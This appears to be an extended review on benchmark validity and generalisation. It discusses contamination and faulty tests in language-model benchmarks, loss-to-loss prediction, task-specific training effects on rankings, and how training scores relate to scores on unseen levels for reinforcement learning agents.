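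The broken tasks on SWE-bench Pro cannot all reject correct solutions, because the best score had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the maximum would be 70%. Even if the best model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers gave this label to 9.4% of the benchmark, and the automated review gave it to 4.1%. Such tests move points to the right, as contamination does, even if the model has never seen the tasks.

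### Telling the causes apart

The position of one point can't identify the cause of a drop. It helps to know who else loses points on the new test.

| Cause | Who loses points on the new test | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination of the old test | Models that saw the old items | Search the training data, or reword the old items |
| Adaptive overfitting to the old test | Models chosen by their scores on it | Compare with a secret test from the same source |
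| Harder new items | Nearly all models, and people | Give people both tests under the same conditions |
| Strict or wrong scoring on the new test | Models and people with correct answers | Have experts inspect the rejected answers |

GSM1k comes closest to a complete design, because it has a large testbed and human scores for both GSM1k and GSM8K. The design rules out the possibility that GSM1k is much harder overall, but it cannot separate the effect of memorising test items from the effects of training on very similar problems or choosing a model by its GSM8K score. Zhang and colleagues also promised to publish the new problems by the end of 2025, so later models may have been trained on them.

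Altered problems keep the topic and most of the structure of the originals, which removes many differences between the two tests. But a model that has memorised a problem may still answer it correctly after rewording, so a small drop in score does not prove that the training data excluded the original problems. A large drop may occur just because the new wording or numbers make the problems harder.

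Another way to check for contamination is to compare scores on problems published before and after a model's training data end. LiveCodeBench, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, continually collects new problems from programming contest sites. Scores on it fell for some models but not others, which makes the ranking on older problems less trustworthy. A cleaner comparison would use two models with different cutoffs. Suppose one model's training data end in January and another's in July. If both do worse on problems from February onwards, those problems are probably harder. If the second model does worse only from August, contamination is the better explanation, although contest topics could still change over time in ways that suit one model better.

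Searching training data is the most direct test, but outsiders can do it only when the data are public. It also shows only that a model could have learned an item, and a few copies may have little effect, as with the Llemma models. Expert audits can find faulty items without a new test, but what they find depends on which items the experts see. The SWE-bench Verified audit covered tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to miss tests that accept bad solutions.

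Small changes in ranking don't require any of these explanations. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) kept the questions and answers of four benchmarks fixed and changed only the weight of each question. Scores changed by up to 10%, and models moved by up to five places in a ranking of 14. A rebuilt benchmark with a slightly different mix of questions can therefore reorder similar models even if every question is sound and no model has seen any of them.

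## What replaces the in-distribution axis for a pretrained language model?

The closest replacement for the in-distribution axis is a model's score after all the models being compared have had the same training for the task. Researchers also use a model's loss on ordinary text or its score on a well-known benchmark, but these are further from the axis's original meaning.

Held-out SQuAD questions are an ID test for models fine-tuned on SQuAD, but a language model trained on much of the public web has no such test set. Its training text is very large and often undisclosed, and each developer uses a different mixture. GSM8K may be new to one model, while another was trained on thousands of similar problems or even on the test questions. GSM8K accuracy on the horizontal axis would then measure different things for different models.

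### Loss on ordinary text

A language model learns by predicting the next token. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. A developer can measure the loss on held-out pretraining text, which gives a true ID score. For the vertical axis, researchers often measure the model's loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, with only the question as context.

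Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six datasets, one of which consisted entirely of computer code. When they plotted each model's training loss against its test loss, the points followed a shifted power law:

$$L_{\mathrm{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\mathrm{train}} - E_{\mathrm{train}})^{\kappa} + E_{\mathrm{test}} .$$

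Here $E_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the lowest loss a model could reach on its training distribution with unlimited size and data, and $E_{\mathrm{test}}$ is the test loss of that ideal model. The researchers estimated both from separate curves and then fitted $K$ and $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 1, the relation is a straight line. If $\kappa$ is below 1, equal reductions in training loss lower the test loss by increasing amounts.

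For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, $E_{\mathrm{train}}$ is 1.97. For HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the fitted values are $K = 0.93$, $\kappa = 1.08$ and $E_{\mathrm{test}} = 2.12$. A model with a training loss of 2.47 should therefore have a HellaSwag loss of $0.93 \times 0.5^{1.08} + 2.12 \approx 2.56$. For ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the fitted values are $K = 4.68$, $\kappa = 0.36$ and $E_{\mathrm{test}} = 0.07$.

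| Training loss | Predicted HellaSwag loss | Predicted ARC-Easy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 3.05 | 4.75 |
| 2.47 | 2.56 | 3.72 |
| 2.22 | 2.33 | 2.91 |

The second reduction in training loss is half the size of the first. The gain on HellaSwag is also about half as large, but the gain on ARC-Easy falls only from 1.03 to 0.81. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that questions like those in ARC-Easy may resemble a rare part of the training text that models fit only when they are larger or have trained for longer. Tu and colleagues explained the late rise on HANS similarly.

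Some curves bend the other way. For models trained on web text with little code, improvements on that text bring smaller and smaller improvements on code. Even at the end of the fitted curve, where the training loss can't fall any further, the predicted loss on code is well above what a model trained on code can reach.

The curves also extrapolated to models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with 20 times the compute of the largest models used for fitting. Brandfonbrener and colleagues predicted the test loss of such a model on a new training dataset, using eight small models trained on that dataset and others already trained on FineWeb-Edu. The average error was 1.6% on HellaSwag and 10.2% on ARC-Easy.

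### Pretraining data determine the curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked what moves a model onto a different curve. They used over 6,000 checkpoints from their own and public models, and changed one part of the training setup at a time. Their own models had up to 420 million parameters and used either Llama's transformer design or Mamba, a very different architecture. They measured the effect of each change as the area between the old and new curves.

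| What changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Length of text the model reads at once | 0.02 |
| Optimiser settings | 0.02 |
| Tokeniser (how the text is split into tokens) | 0.01 |

As in the image results, models moved off a trend mainly when their data changed. Language models with different pretraining fell on the same line after fine-tuning on SQuAD, but without a shared training dataset, each pretraining collection produces its own curve.

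In one comparison, changing the training data affected task loss much more than changing the architecture. After about 8 billion tokens, a Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu and one trained on C4, another web collection, had almost the same average loss on five general text collections (3.63 and 3.61), but their average losses on five tasks were 3.88 and 4.75. For Llama models of about the same size trained on the same two datasets, the task losses were 4.04 and 4.78.

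The relationship is less consistent on individual tasks. The Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on that collection, but their ARC-Easy losses were 5.27 and 5.73. One pair of checkpoints may be weak evidence, but it suggests that equal training losses guarantee only roughly equal test losses.

In most of their plots, Mayilvahanan and colleagues put loss on FineWeb-Edu on the horizontal axis for every model, including those trained on other collections. The axis is therefore in-distribution for only some of the models, and part of the distance between two curves reflects how closely each group's training data resembles FineWeb-Edu. They reached the same conclusions with C4 on the axis, so the importance of the data doesn't depend on this choice. But a developer's own held-out text is an in-distribution test only for models trained on the same mixture.

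### Why accuracy can jump while loss falls smoothly

A model's accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 3%. After more training, it gives them 4% and 5%. The loss on the correct answer has fallen from 3.91 to 3.22, but the model still gets the question wrong. If the correct answer then rises to 6% while the wrong one stays at 5%, the loss falls by only another 0.41, but the model now gets the question right.

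Accuracy on a whole benchmark can stay near chance while the loss steadily improves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' Mamba models never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, yet their loss on it followed the power law. An accuracy plot would have shown a flat stretch like those on HANS and ANLI.

A power law can't describe this flat stretch, because it predicts ever larger errors for weaker models, while the error of a model that guesses has a limit. Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted power laws to error rates and found that the fit was fairly good for an average over seven tasks but systematically wrong for HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. Adding a limit at chance level improved the fit on HellaSwag and MMLU, but may have worsened it on other tasks.

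They also found roughly the same relation between loss on the correct answer and error rate whichever dataset the models had trained on. Pretraining data therefore seem to affect accuracy mainly by changing the loss on the task. The sudden jumps arise in the last step, when scoring turns probabilities into right or wrong answers.

### A few factors behind many benchmarks

People who don't know a model's training data usually put a reference benchmark on the horizontal axis, and this often predicts performance well. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) compared about 100 public models and found that a small number of underlying capabilities could explain their performance on many tasks. In this account, model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those capabilities. Simple benchmarks predicted how well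 models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

A single shared factor is enough to produce a straight line between any two benchmarks. Suppose that model $m$ has a general ability $c_m$ and that its score on benchmark $b$ is $s_{m,b} = \mu_b + w_b c_m$, where $\mu_b$ sets the benchmark's difficulty and $w_b$ its sensitivity to ability. Then

$$s_{m,2} = \mu_2 + \frac{w_2}{w_1}\,(s_{m,1} - \mu_1).$$

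This equation has no term for the models' training data. The line appears whether both benchmarks resemble that data, only one does, or neither does.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), a different team from the one that built GSM1k, tested the idea on 24 benchmarks and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That combination accounted for 70% of the variation, and the next accounted for 13%.

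Benchmarks can still disagree considerably about individual models. The average Kendall's $\tau$ between two benchmarks was 0.52. $\tau$ is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs on average. Even the two mathematics benchmarks, which cover similar subjects, had a $\tau$ of only 0.55.

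A strong correlation between two benchmarks therefore means that one score helps predict the other, but it doesn't show that a skill learned on familiar data has carried over to unfamiliar data. Larger models with more training may do better on both benchmarks, or developers may have trained their models for both.

The models may also have practised the same question format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared models trained before and after November 2023. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in their usual form, where a model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation, newer models were no better than older ones with the same training compute. When the prompt listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large advantage. Scoring MMLU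 by the most probable continuation instead removed the newer models' advantage on it.

The newer models had evidently become better at answering multiple-choice questions. This skill raises scores on every benchmark in that format, which strengthens the correlation between them even if the models know no more about the subjects. A model trained on the format scores higher on both benchmarks and may stay on the linear trend.

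### Giving every model the same task training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call such preparation "training on the test task". Unlike contamination, it needs no test questions in the training data, and they regard it as legitimate or at least unavoidable. They correct for it by giving every model the same large amount of this preparation before the test.

They studied 56 base models, which had no separate instruction training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. To compare older and newer models at equal compute, they fitted

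$$A = \alpha\,\max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the point at which models begin to do better than chance, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the newer models' remaining advantage was small and not statistically significant. Models also moved in the rankings by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one moved by 21 places on GSM8K.

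A second experiment supports this explanation. Fine-tuning only some of the older models created a gap much like the one between older and newer models, and fine-tuning both groups then removed it.

This training also made progress look less sudden. Before it, older models pretrained with less than about $10^{22}$ computing operations did no better than chance on MMLU. After training on 64,000 examples, they beat chance from about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations. The R² of a straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute rose from 0.63 to 0.95. Some flat stretches in accuracy plots may therefore come from models that have relevant knowledge but can't yet use it in the test.

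The newer models' advantage on GSM8K may partly reflect real mathematical skill, because solving 600,000 mathematics problems can teach mathematics as well as the format of a test. The experiment shows that other models can gain the same advantage through further training, but a user who doesn't plan to train a model still benefits from choosing one that already has it.

### More consistent rankings after training

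In their larger study, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each of the 61 models separately on each benchmark's own training data.

| Measure | Without task training | After task training |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's $\tau$ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Variation explained by the main factor | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |
| Average Kendall's $\tau$ between text loss and benchmarks | 0.48 | 0.74 |

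Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The figures may be somewhat inflated, since the study excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. The models also range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and models this different are easier to rank consistently than closely matched ones.

The last row of the table links task training to loss on text. Zhang and colleagues measured this loss on Wikipedia, StackExchange and arXiv pages from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For base models, the loss before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average $\tau$ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the average $\tau$ was only 0.51, because instruction training tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Loss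 is therefore a poor horizontal axis for a plot that mixes base and chat models.

Equal training also requires choosing the training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, varied by over 16 percentage points depending on the dataset.

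Their alternative first trains the model on just one labelled example, rewarding correct answers. The model then answers each of the benchmark's questions many times, without seeing the solutions, and receives a reward when an answer matches its most common answer to that question. Using a different labelled example changed the MATH500 result by less than one point. Training on test questions could inflate the scores, but when the researchers trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half, the scores on the two halves were nearly equal.

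Reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B score an average of 27 points higher than the base model in published results. Most of this gap disappeared after every model went through this procedure. Versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage, so the procedure doesn't make all models equal. Because the procedure is itself a form of reasoning training, the result shows that the base model can acquire much of this skill with little training, but not that it already had the skill in usable form.

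### Which axis keeps the original meaning?

Giving every model the same training on a task can restore the original plot's common ID distribution, but the vertical axis measures OOD performance only if the models aren't also trained for the second test. Zhang and colleagues trained for every benchmark separately, so both scores in each of their comparisons are ID scores. Their result shows that a model that learns one task well usually learns others well. This is useful for choosing a model to fine-tune, but it isn't evidence of robustness to a shift.

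Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues come closer in one experiment, where they fine-tuned the models on the multiple-choice questions collected for MMLU and then tested them on HellaSwag. The gap between older and newer models again disappeared. To turn this into the original plot, one would hold back some of the fine-tuning questions and plot accuracy on them on the horizontal axis, with HellaSwag accuracy on the vertical. This is essentially the design of the SQuAD experiments, with more varied models.

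The main drawback is that the training can change the robustness the plot is meant to measure. In question answering, effective robustness fell as models saw more SQuAD examples, so giving every model a lot of the same training could remove real differences in robustness along with differences in preparation. Testing the models after different amounts of training would show how much of a model's advantage remains. Another drawback is that the results would describe the fine-tuned models, which may behave differently from the versions people use.

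Loss on held-out text measures in-distribution performance in the literal sense and doesn't require changing the models. It is the better choice for a developer comparing models trained on the same known data. Its weakness is that the two axes measure different skills, such as predicting web text and answering science questions.

When outsiders can't fine-tune a commercial model or find out what data it was trained on, a reference benchmark may be the only practical axis. But they can't interpret a position above the line as robustness without knowing how each developer prepared its models for the two benchmarks.

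## Do agents that score higher on training levels score higher on new ones?

In many video games, reinforcement learning algorithms that score higher on their training levels also score higher on new ones, but in some games the two scores are nearly unrelated. The main evidence comes from seven algorithms tested on 16 games. In ten of the games, the algorithms' ranking on training levels at least partly matched their ranking on new levels. The new levels in such experiments usually come from the same program as the training levels, so the results are about generalisation to unseen examples and provide little evidence about what happens when the distribution changes.

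### Agents, policies and level generators

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each step, such as an image of the screen, then takes an action and may get a reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) describes, for example, the game Ninja, in which the agent jumps between narrow ledges and avoids bombs to reach a mushroom. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the mushroom and nothing otherwise.

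A level generator is a program that turns a random seed into a level. Different seeds give levels with the same rules and goal but different layouts, obstacles and backgrounds. Researchers can therefore train an agent on a fixed set of seeds and test it on others, which is still the standard method. For instance, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains agents on levels 0 to 199 of each game and tests them on levels numbered from 200.

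The same generator makes the training and held-out levels, so the held-out levels are in-distribution. A plot of training return against test return therefore compares performance on seen and unseen levels from one distribution. The accuracy-on-the-line plots for images and text instead compare accuracy on unseen examples from two distributions. They leave out training accuracy, which is 100% for a classifier that has memorised its training images, however well or badly it does on others.

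Testing an agent on new levels from the same generator can't reveal a weakness that only shows up when the generator changes. In CoinRun, a game where the agent must reach a coin, the coin is always at the far right. An agent that has learned to run right could do as well on every new level as one that has learned to look for the coin. To tell the two apart, the generator would have to be changed to put the coin somewhere else.

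### More training levels, lower training scores

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced CoinRun and trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply. The only reward is for the coin, so the score can be read as the percentage of levels completed. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The researchers used two neural networks, the small Nature-CNN and the deeper IMPALA-CNN, and repeated each experiment five times.

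| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, new | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Training the small network on more levels lowers its training score over most of the range but raises its score on new levels across the whole range. Across all nine training set sizes in the study, the correlation between the two scores is −0.89. An agent can memorise 100 levels and score almost perfectly on them while learning little that helps it on new ones.

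By contrast, switching the network from Nature-CNN to IMPALA-CNN raises scores on both training levels and new ones when agents train on 500 levels. The trend between the two scores can therefore be rising or falling depending on how the agents differ, much as it was for text models that relied on a shortcut to different degrees. Algorithms can be compared by their training scores only if they all train on the same number of levels.

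Training scores can also rise again when the training set gets very large. CoinRun-Platforms is a harder variant with several coins per level, where a near-optimal agent averages about 20 points. Agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600 training levels, the scores were 10.4 and 8.9, and with 409,600, both were 15.2. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training scores to the mix of easy and hard levels, which works as a curriculum. With enough levels, the agent learns skills on some that also help it on others. In supervised learning, by contrast, a larger training set usually lowers the training score.

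### Procgen and the fixed sequence

CoinRun became the first game of Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, to train agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and closing the generalization gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point again increased training return.

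Such experiments take a lot of computation, so the researchers recommend a single training set of 500 levels, or 200 in an easier version of the games that takes about an eighth as much. They chose 500 because generalisation begins to appear near that size. Much of the gap between scores on training levels and new ones therefore comes from the benchmark's design, and it would shrink with more training levels.

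The games also have different scoring systems. To average over them, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each return,

$$R_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are constants that roughly bound the return in each game. This puts nearly all scores between 0 and 1, but it doesn't turn them into proportions of right answers. The usual argument for probit axes therefore still doesn't apply, except in games like CoinRun and Ninja where a level is simply completed or not.

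A small gap between scores on training levels and new levels doesn't necessarily mean that an agent generalizes well. In some games, agents had a small gap only because they did badly on training levels too. An agent that acts at random has no gap, just as a classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy under a distribution shift.

The largest gap between training and test performance came from an experiment with a fixed sequence of levels. The agent always began on the same first level, moved to the next when it succeeded, and returned to the first when it failed. This roughly imitates the older Atari benchmark, where agents train and are tested on the same games. Agents rarely got past the twentieth level, but in most games they became competent on the first several. When the researchers put the levels in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the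 game in general, even though their training return had improved.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that algorithms such as PPO still do significantly worse on new levels than on training levels in all 16 games.

### Seven algorithms on 16 games

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether algorithms with a higher training return also do better on new levels. They compared seven PPO-based algorithms after 25 million training steps and computed a rank correlation for each game. The table gives the rank correlations calculated from their published average scores.

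The algorithm PLR picks training levels in a way that lowers the agent's training return, while the other six algorithms draw them evenly. In the game StarPilot, PLR scored 2.6 on training levels and 27.9 on new ones. Its training score is probably an average over the levels it picked, which would make it not comparable with the others. The table therefore gives correlations both with and without PLR, and its two columns of average returns exclude PLR.

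| Game | Rank correlation, all seven | Rank correlation, without PLR | Average training return | Average return on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BossFight | 0.89 | 0.83 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| Leaper | 0.89 | 0.83 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| CaveFlyer | 0.83 | 0.84 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| StarPilot | 0.82 | 0.83 | 36.2 | 34.7 |
| Plunder | 0.79 | 1.00 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| BigFish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 16.5 | 11.3 |
| Chaser | 0.71 | 0.89 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
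| CoinRun | 0.62 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Jumper | 0.46 | 0.13 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| Climber | 0.24 | 0.23 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Dodgeball | −0.04 | −0.14 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Ninja | −0.07 | 0.55 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| FruitBot | −0.07 | 0.26 | 29.7 | 27.6 |
| Heist | −0.18 | −0.20 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| Miner | −0.32 | −0.03 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Maze | −0.44 | −0.55 | 8.1 | 5.5 |

For the games with a positive correlation, Jiang and colleagues describe the relation as almost linear with a slope of 1, which they interpret as almost no generalization gap. Plunder fits this description well. A line through its six points (without PLR) has a slope of 0.96 and an R² of 0.99, and the average gap is 1.4 points on scores that range from about 5 to 25.

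But a slope of 1 means a zero gap only if the intercept is also zero. In BigFish, the line through the same six algorithms has a slope of 1.07, yet their scores fall by an average of 5.2 points on new levels, almost a third of the training return. PPO's score, for example, falls from 9.2 to 3.7.

Jiang and colleagues also plot all the games with a positive correlation together, but such a plot can look straight simply because games have different score scales. Agents score around 35 in StarPilot and around 6 in Leaper, on both training levels and new ones, so the points will spread out along a line near the diagonal even if the algorithms within each game follow no trend. The relation within a single game is the better test.

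### How far can seven points be trusted?

With seven algorithms, a rank correlation of about 0.79 or stronger, positive or negative, would arise by chance less than one time in 20. The correlations in five of the 16 games are this strong, and all five are positive, so there is no good evidence that a higher training return goes with a lower return on new levels in any game.

A single algorithm can also strongly affect the correlation. In Climber, the algorithm PPG has one of the two highest training returns (10.2) and by far the lowest return on new levels (2.8). Removing PPG and PLR raises the rank correlation from 0.23 to 0.90. The data points are also not fully independent, because IDAAC is a variant of DAAC and scores almost the same in most games.

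Jiang and colleagues observe that most games with negative correlations are either nearly solved or too hard for current methods. The narrow range of scores in such games could hide a trend. In FruitBot, for example, the seven scores on new levels all lie between 26.2 and 28.6, and repeated runs of one algorithm vary by about a point.

Maze is different because the training scores do vary. PPO scored 9.1 on training levels and IDAAC scored 6.4, but on new levels they scored 5.5 and 5.6. The line is nearly flat, so the training score would be a poor measure of progress here. PPO evidently learned more about its training mazes, but none of that helped in new ones.

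The results only partly support the claim by Jiang and colleagues that the main bottleneck in reinforcement learning is learning the training levels, rather than generalising from them. In Plunder, the gap between training and new levels is small and algorithms differ greatly in how well they learn the training levels, so better training should help. In Ninja, PPG's training return of 8.9 means that it completes about 89% of its training levels, but it completes only about 66% of new ones, so most of the room for improvement is in generalisation.

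They expect a different pattern for value-based methods, which estimate how much reward each action will bring and choose the best. But all seven algorithms in the comparison adjust the policy directly. The linear trend in image classifiers was surprising because it held across such varied models, and a similarly narrow set of classifiers would leave out most of that variety.

### Rankings in the 2020 competition

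*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a 2020 Procgen competition, which also bear on how stable rankings are. The ten finalists trained agents on the 16 public games and four secret ones, with 8 million steps per game. One track limited training to 200 levels of each game and the other allowed unlimited levels.

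For the ten finalists, the rank correlation between the track with unlimited training levels and the track with 200 is only 0.30. One entrant came second with unlimited levels and eighth with 200. The team MSRL rose from seventh to second, and its normalised return dropped the least of all finalists, from 0.67 to 0.53. It used ordinary PPO with careful tuning and a penalty on large weights, a standard way to reduce overfitting.

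An algorithm that learns quickly from a constant supply of new levels is therefore not necessarily good at learning general skills from a few. But this result doesn't compare training scores with test scores, since both tracks scored agents on randomly sampled levels. The finalists could also submit different programs to the two tracks, which may account for some of the changes in rank. And they were the best of 50 teams in the second round, so their scores fell in a narrow range.

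### Simulated robots under noise and changed physics

Results from simulated robots point in the opposite direction from most Procgen games. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), a different team from the one behind MMLU-CF, trained agents on five control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk or balancing a pole on a cart. They then tested the agents under conditions that the standard training didn't include:

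- noise in what the agent observes
- noise in the actions it carries out
- physical properties that change at every step, such as wind
- physical properties that differ from training but stay fixed during an episode, such as a heavier body.

For each condition, they added up the test returns over a range of strengths, from no change to a large change. They then correlated this total with training return across seven variants of PPO.

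| Task | Observation noise | Action noise | Changing physics | Different physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | −0.76 | −0.72 | −0.46 | −0.42 |
| Hopper | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.95 | −0.84 | −0.05 | −0.48 |
| Pendulum | −0.13 | −0.58 | −0.67 | −0.63 |
| Double pendulum | −0.03 | −0.73 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Eighteen of the 20 correlations are negative, and the average is −0.43. Zhao and colleagues conclude that researchers who choose the method with the highest training return will often pick the least robust one. Within a single training run on the walking task, training return and total test return rose together at first, but the test return fell as training continued.

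Each correlation is also computed from seven points. Only three of the 20, one for the walker and two for HalfCheetah, are individually strong enough to be unlikely by chance. The four correlations for each task use the same seven training returns, so the 20 are closer to five independent results. It is still hard to dismiss the fact that most are negative, but the size of any one correlation means little.

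Two differences from Procgen could explain the change of sign. First, noise and altered physics change the distribution, albeit synthetically, while new Procgen levels come from the same distribution as the training levels. A policy tuned closely to noiseless sensors and one body weight can perform much worse when either changes.

The choice of methods may matter just as much. Zhao and colleagues included modifications meant to limit overfitting, such as a network with 16 units per layer instead of 64 and a bonus for more varied actions. The smaller network often generalised better than the larger one. A testbed of such variants will tend to show a trade-off, as Teney and colleagues' text classifiers did. A testbed of algorithms ranging from weak to strong might show a rising trend on the same robots.

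Training return is also a poor choice for the horizontal axis when agents train under different conditions. On the walking task, PPO had a training return of about 3,129 without noise and 1,424 with noisy observations. Both agents scored almost the same when the researchers tested them without noise, at 3,724 and 3,683. With noise in the test, the agent trained with noise did better, at 3,036 compared with 2,522, even though its training return was less than half as high. Testing every agent under the same conditions and plotting that score instead would remove this problem.

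### What happens when the generator changes

To test for accuracy on the line with agents, one would plot their return on unseen levels from the training generator against their return on levels from a different generator. A robot navigation experiment provides scores of both kinds. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, trained policies to drive a simulated robot to a goal using distance readings from a laser scanner. They used four map generators:

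- sparse maps, with scattered obstacles in open space
- mazes with corridors and dead ends
- graph maps, which are networks of passages that meet at irregular angles
- tile maps, assembled from small pieces according to rules about which pieces can be neighbours.

The researchers trained each policy on maps from one generator or from all four, using new maps throughout training. They then tested it on 1,000 maps from each generator and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives the percentage of maps on which the robot reached the goal.

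| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse maps | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 |
| Graph maps | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| Tile maps | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

The policy trained on sparse maps had the best score on its own generator and the worst average on the others. It would look excellent under the standard Procgen method, which tests only on new levels from the same generator. In mazes, it crashed in 96.7% of cases and never ran out of time, so getting lost does not explain its failures. On tile maps, by contrast, the policy trained on mazes ran out of time more often than it crashed.

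Transfer is also far from symmetric. Agents lose much less performance going from mazes to sparse maps than from sparse maps to mazes, so a single distance between two generators can't describe the shift. Training on tile maps, which combine open areas with narrow corridors, gave the best results of any single generator, even though tile maps aren't the hardest. Variety seems to matter more than difficulty here. Similarly, when Andres and colleagues trained agents to imitate recorded play in two Procgen games, recordings of more varied play helped more on new levels than recordings of better play.

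An earlier result supports this. According to Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun paper, Justesen and colleagues found in 2018 that an agent's success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generators had made its training levels. Moving from generated levels to human-designed ones is a natural shift, and closer to what a deployed agent would face than moving to levels generated from new seeds.

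These results don't show that a linear trend fails for agents, because the policies in the navigation table differ in their training data, and such differences also move image classifiers and language models off a trend. For example, the policy trained on sparse maps and the policy trained on all four generators score within half a point of each other on sparse maps but 73 points apart in mazes, and only the second had trained in mazes. A fair test would train many policies on sparse maps alone, with different networks, algorithms and lengths of training, and plot their scores on new sparse maps against their scores on graph maps.

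Testbeds large enough for this exist. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and measured their average reward on 500 unseen levels. They wanted to predict that reward from simple statistics of each network's weights, such as the mean and variance in every layer, without using the agent's training return. Running the same agents on a modified CoinRun generator would provide the out-of-distribution rewards to plot on the vertical axis. However, each agent trained for only 150,000 steps, compared with the 25 million recommended for the easy version of Procgen, so the plot would mostly show agents early in learning.

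## Why do sequences of decisions complicate the trend?

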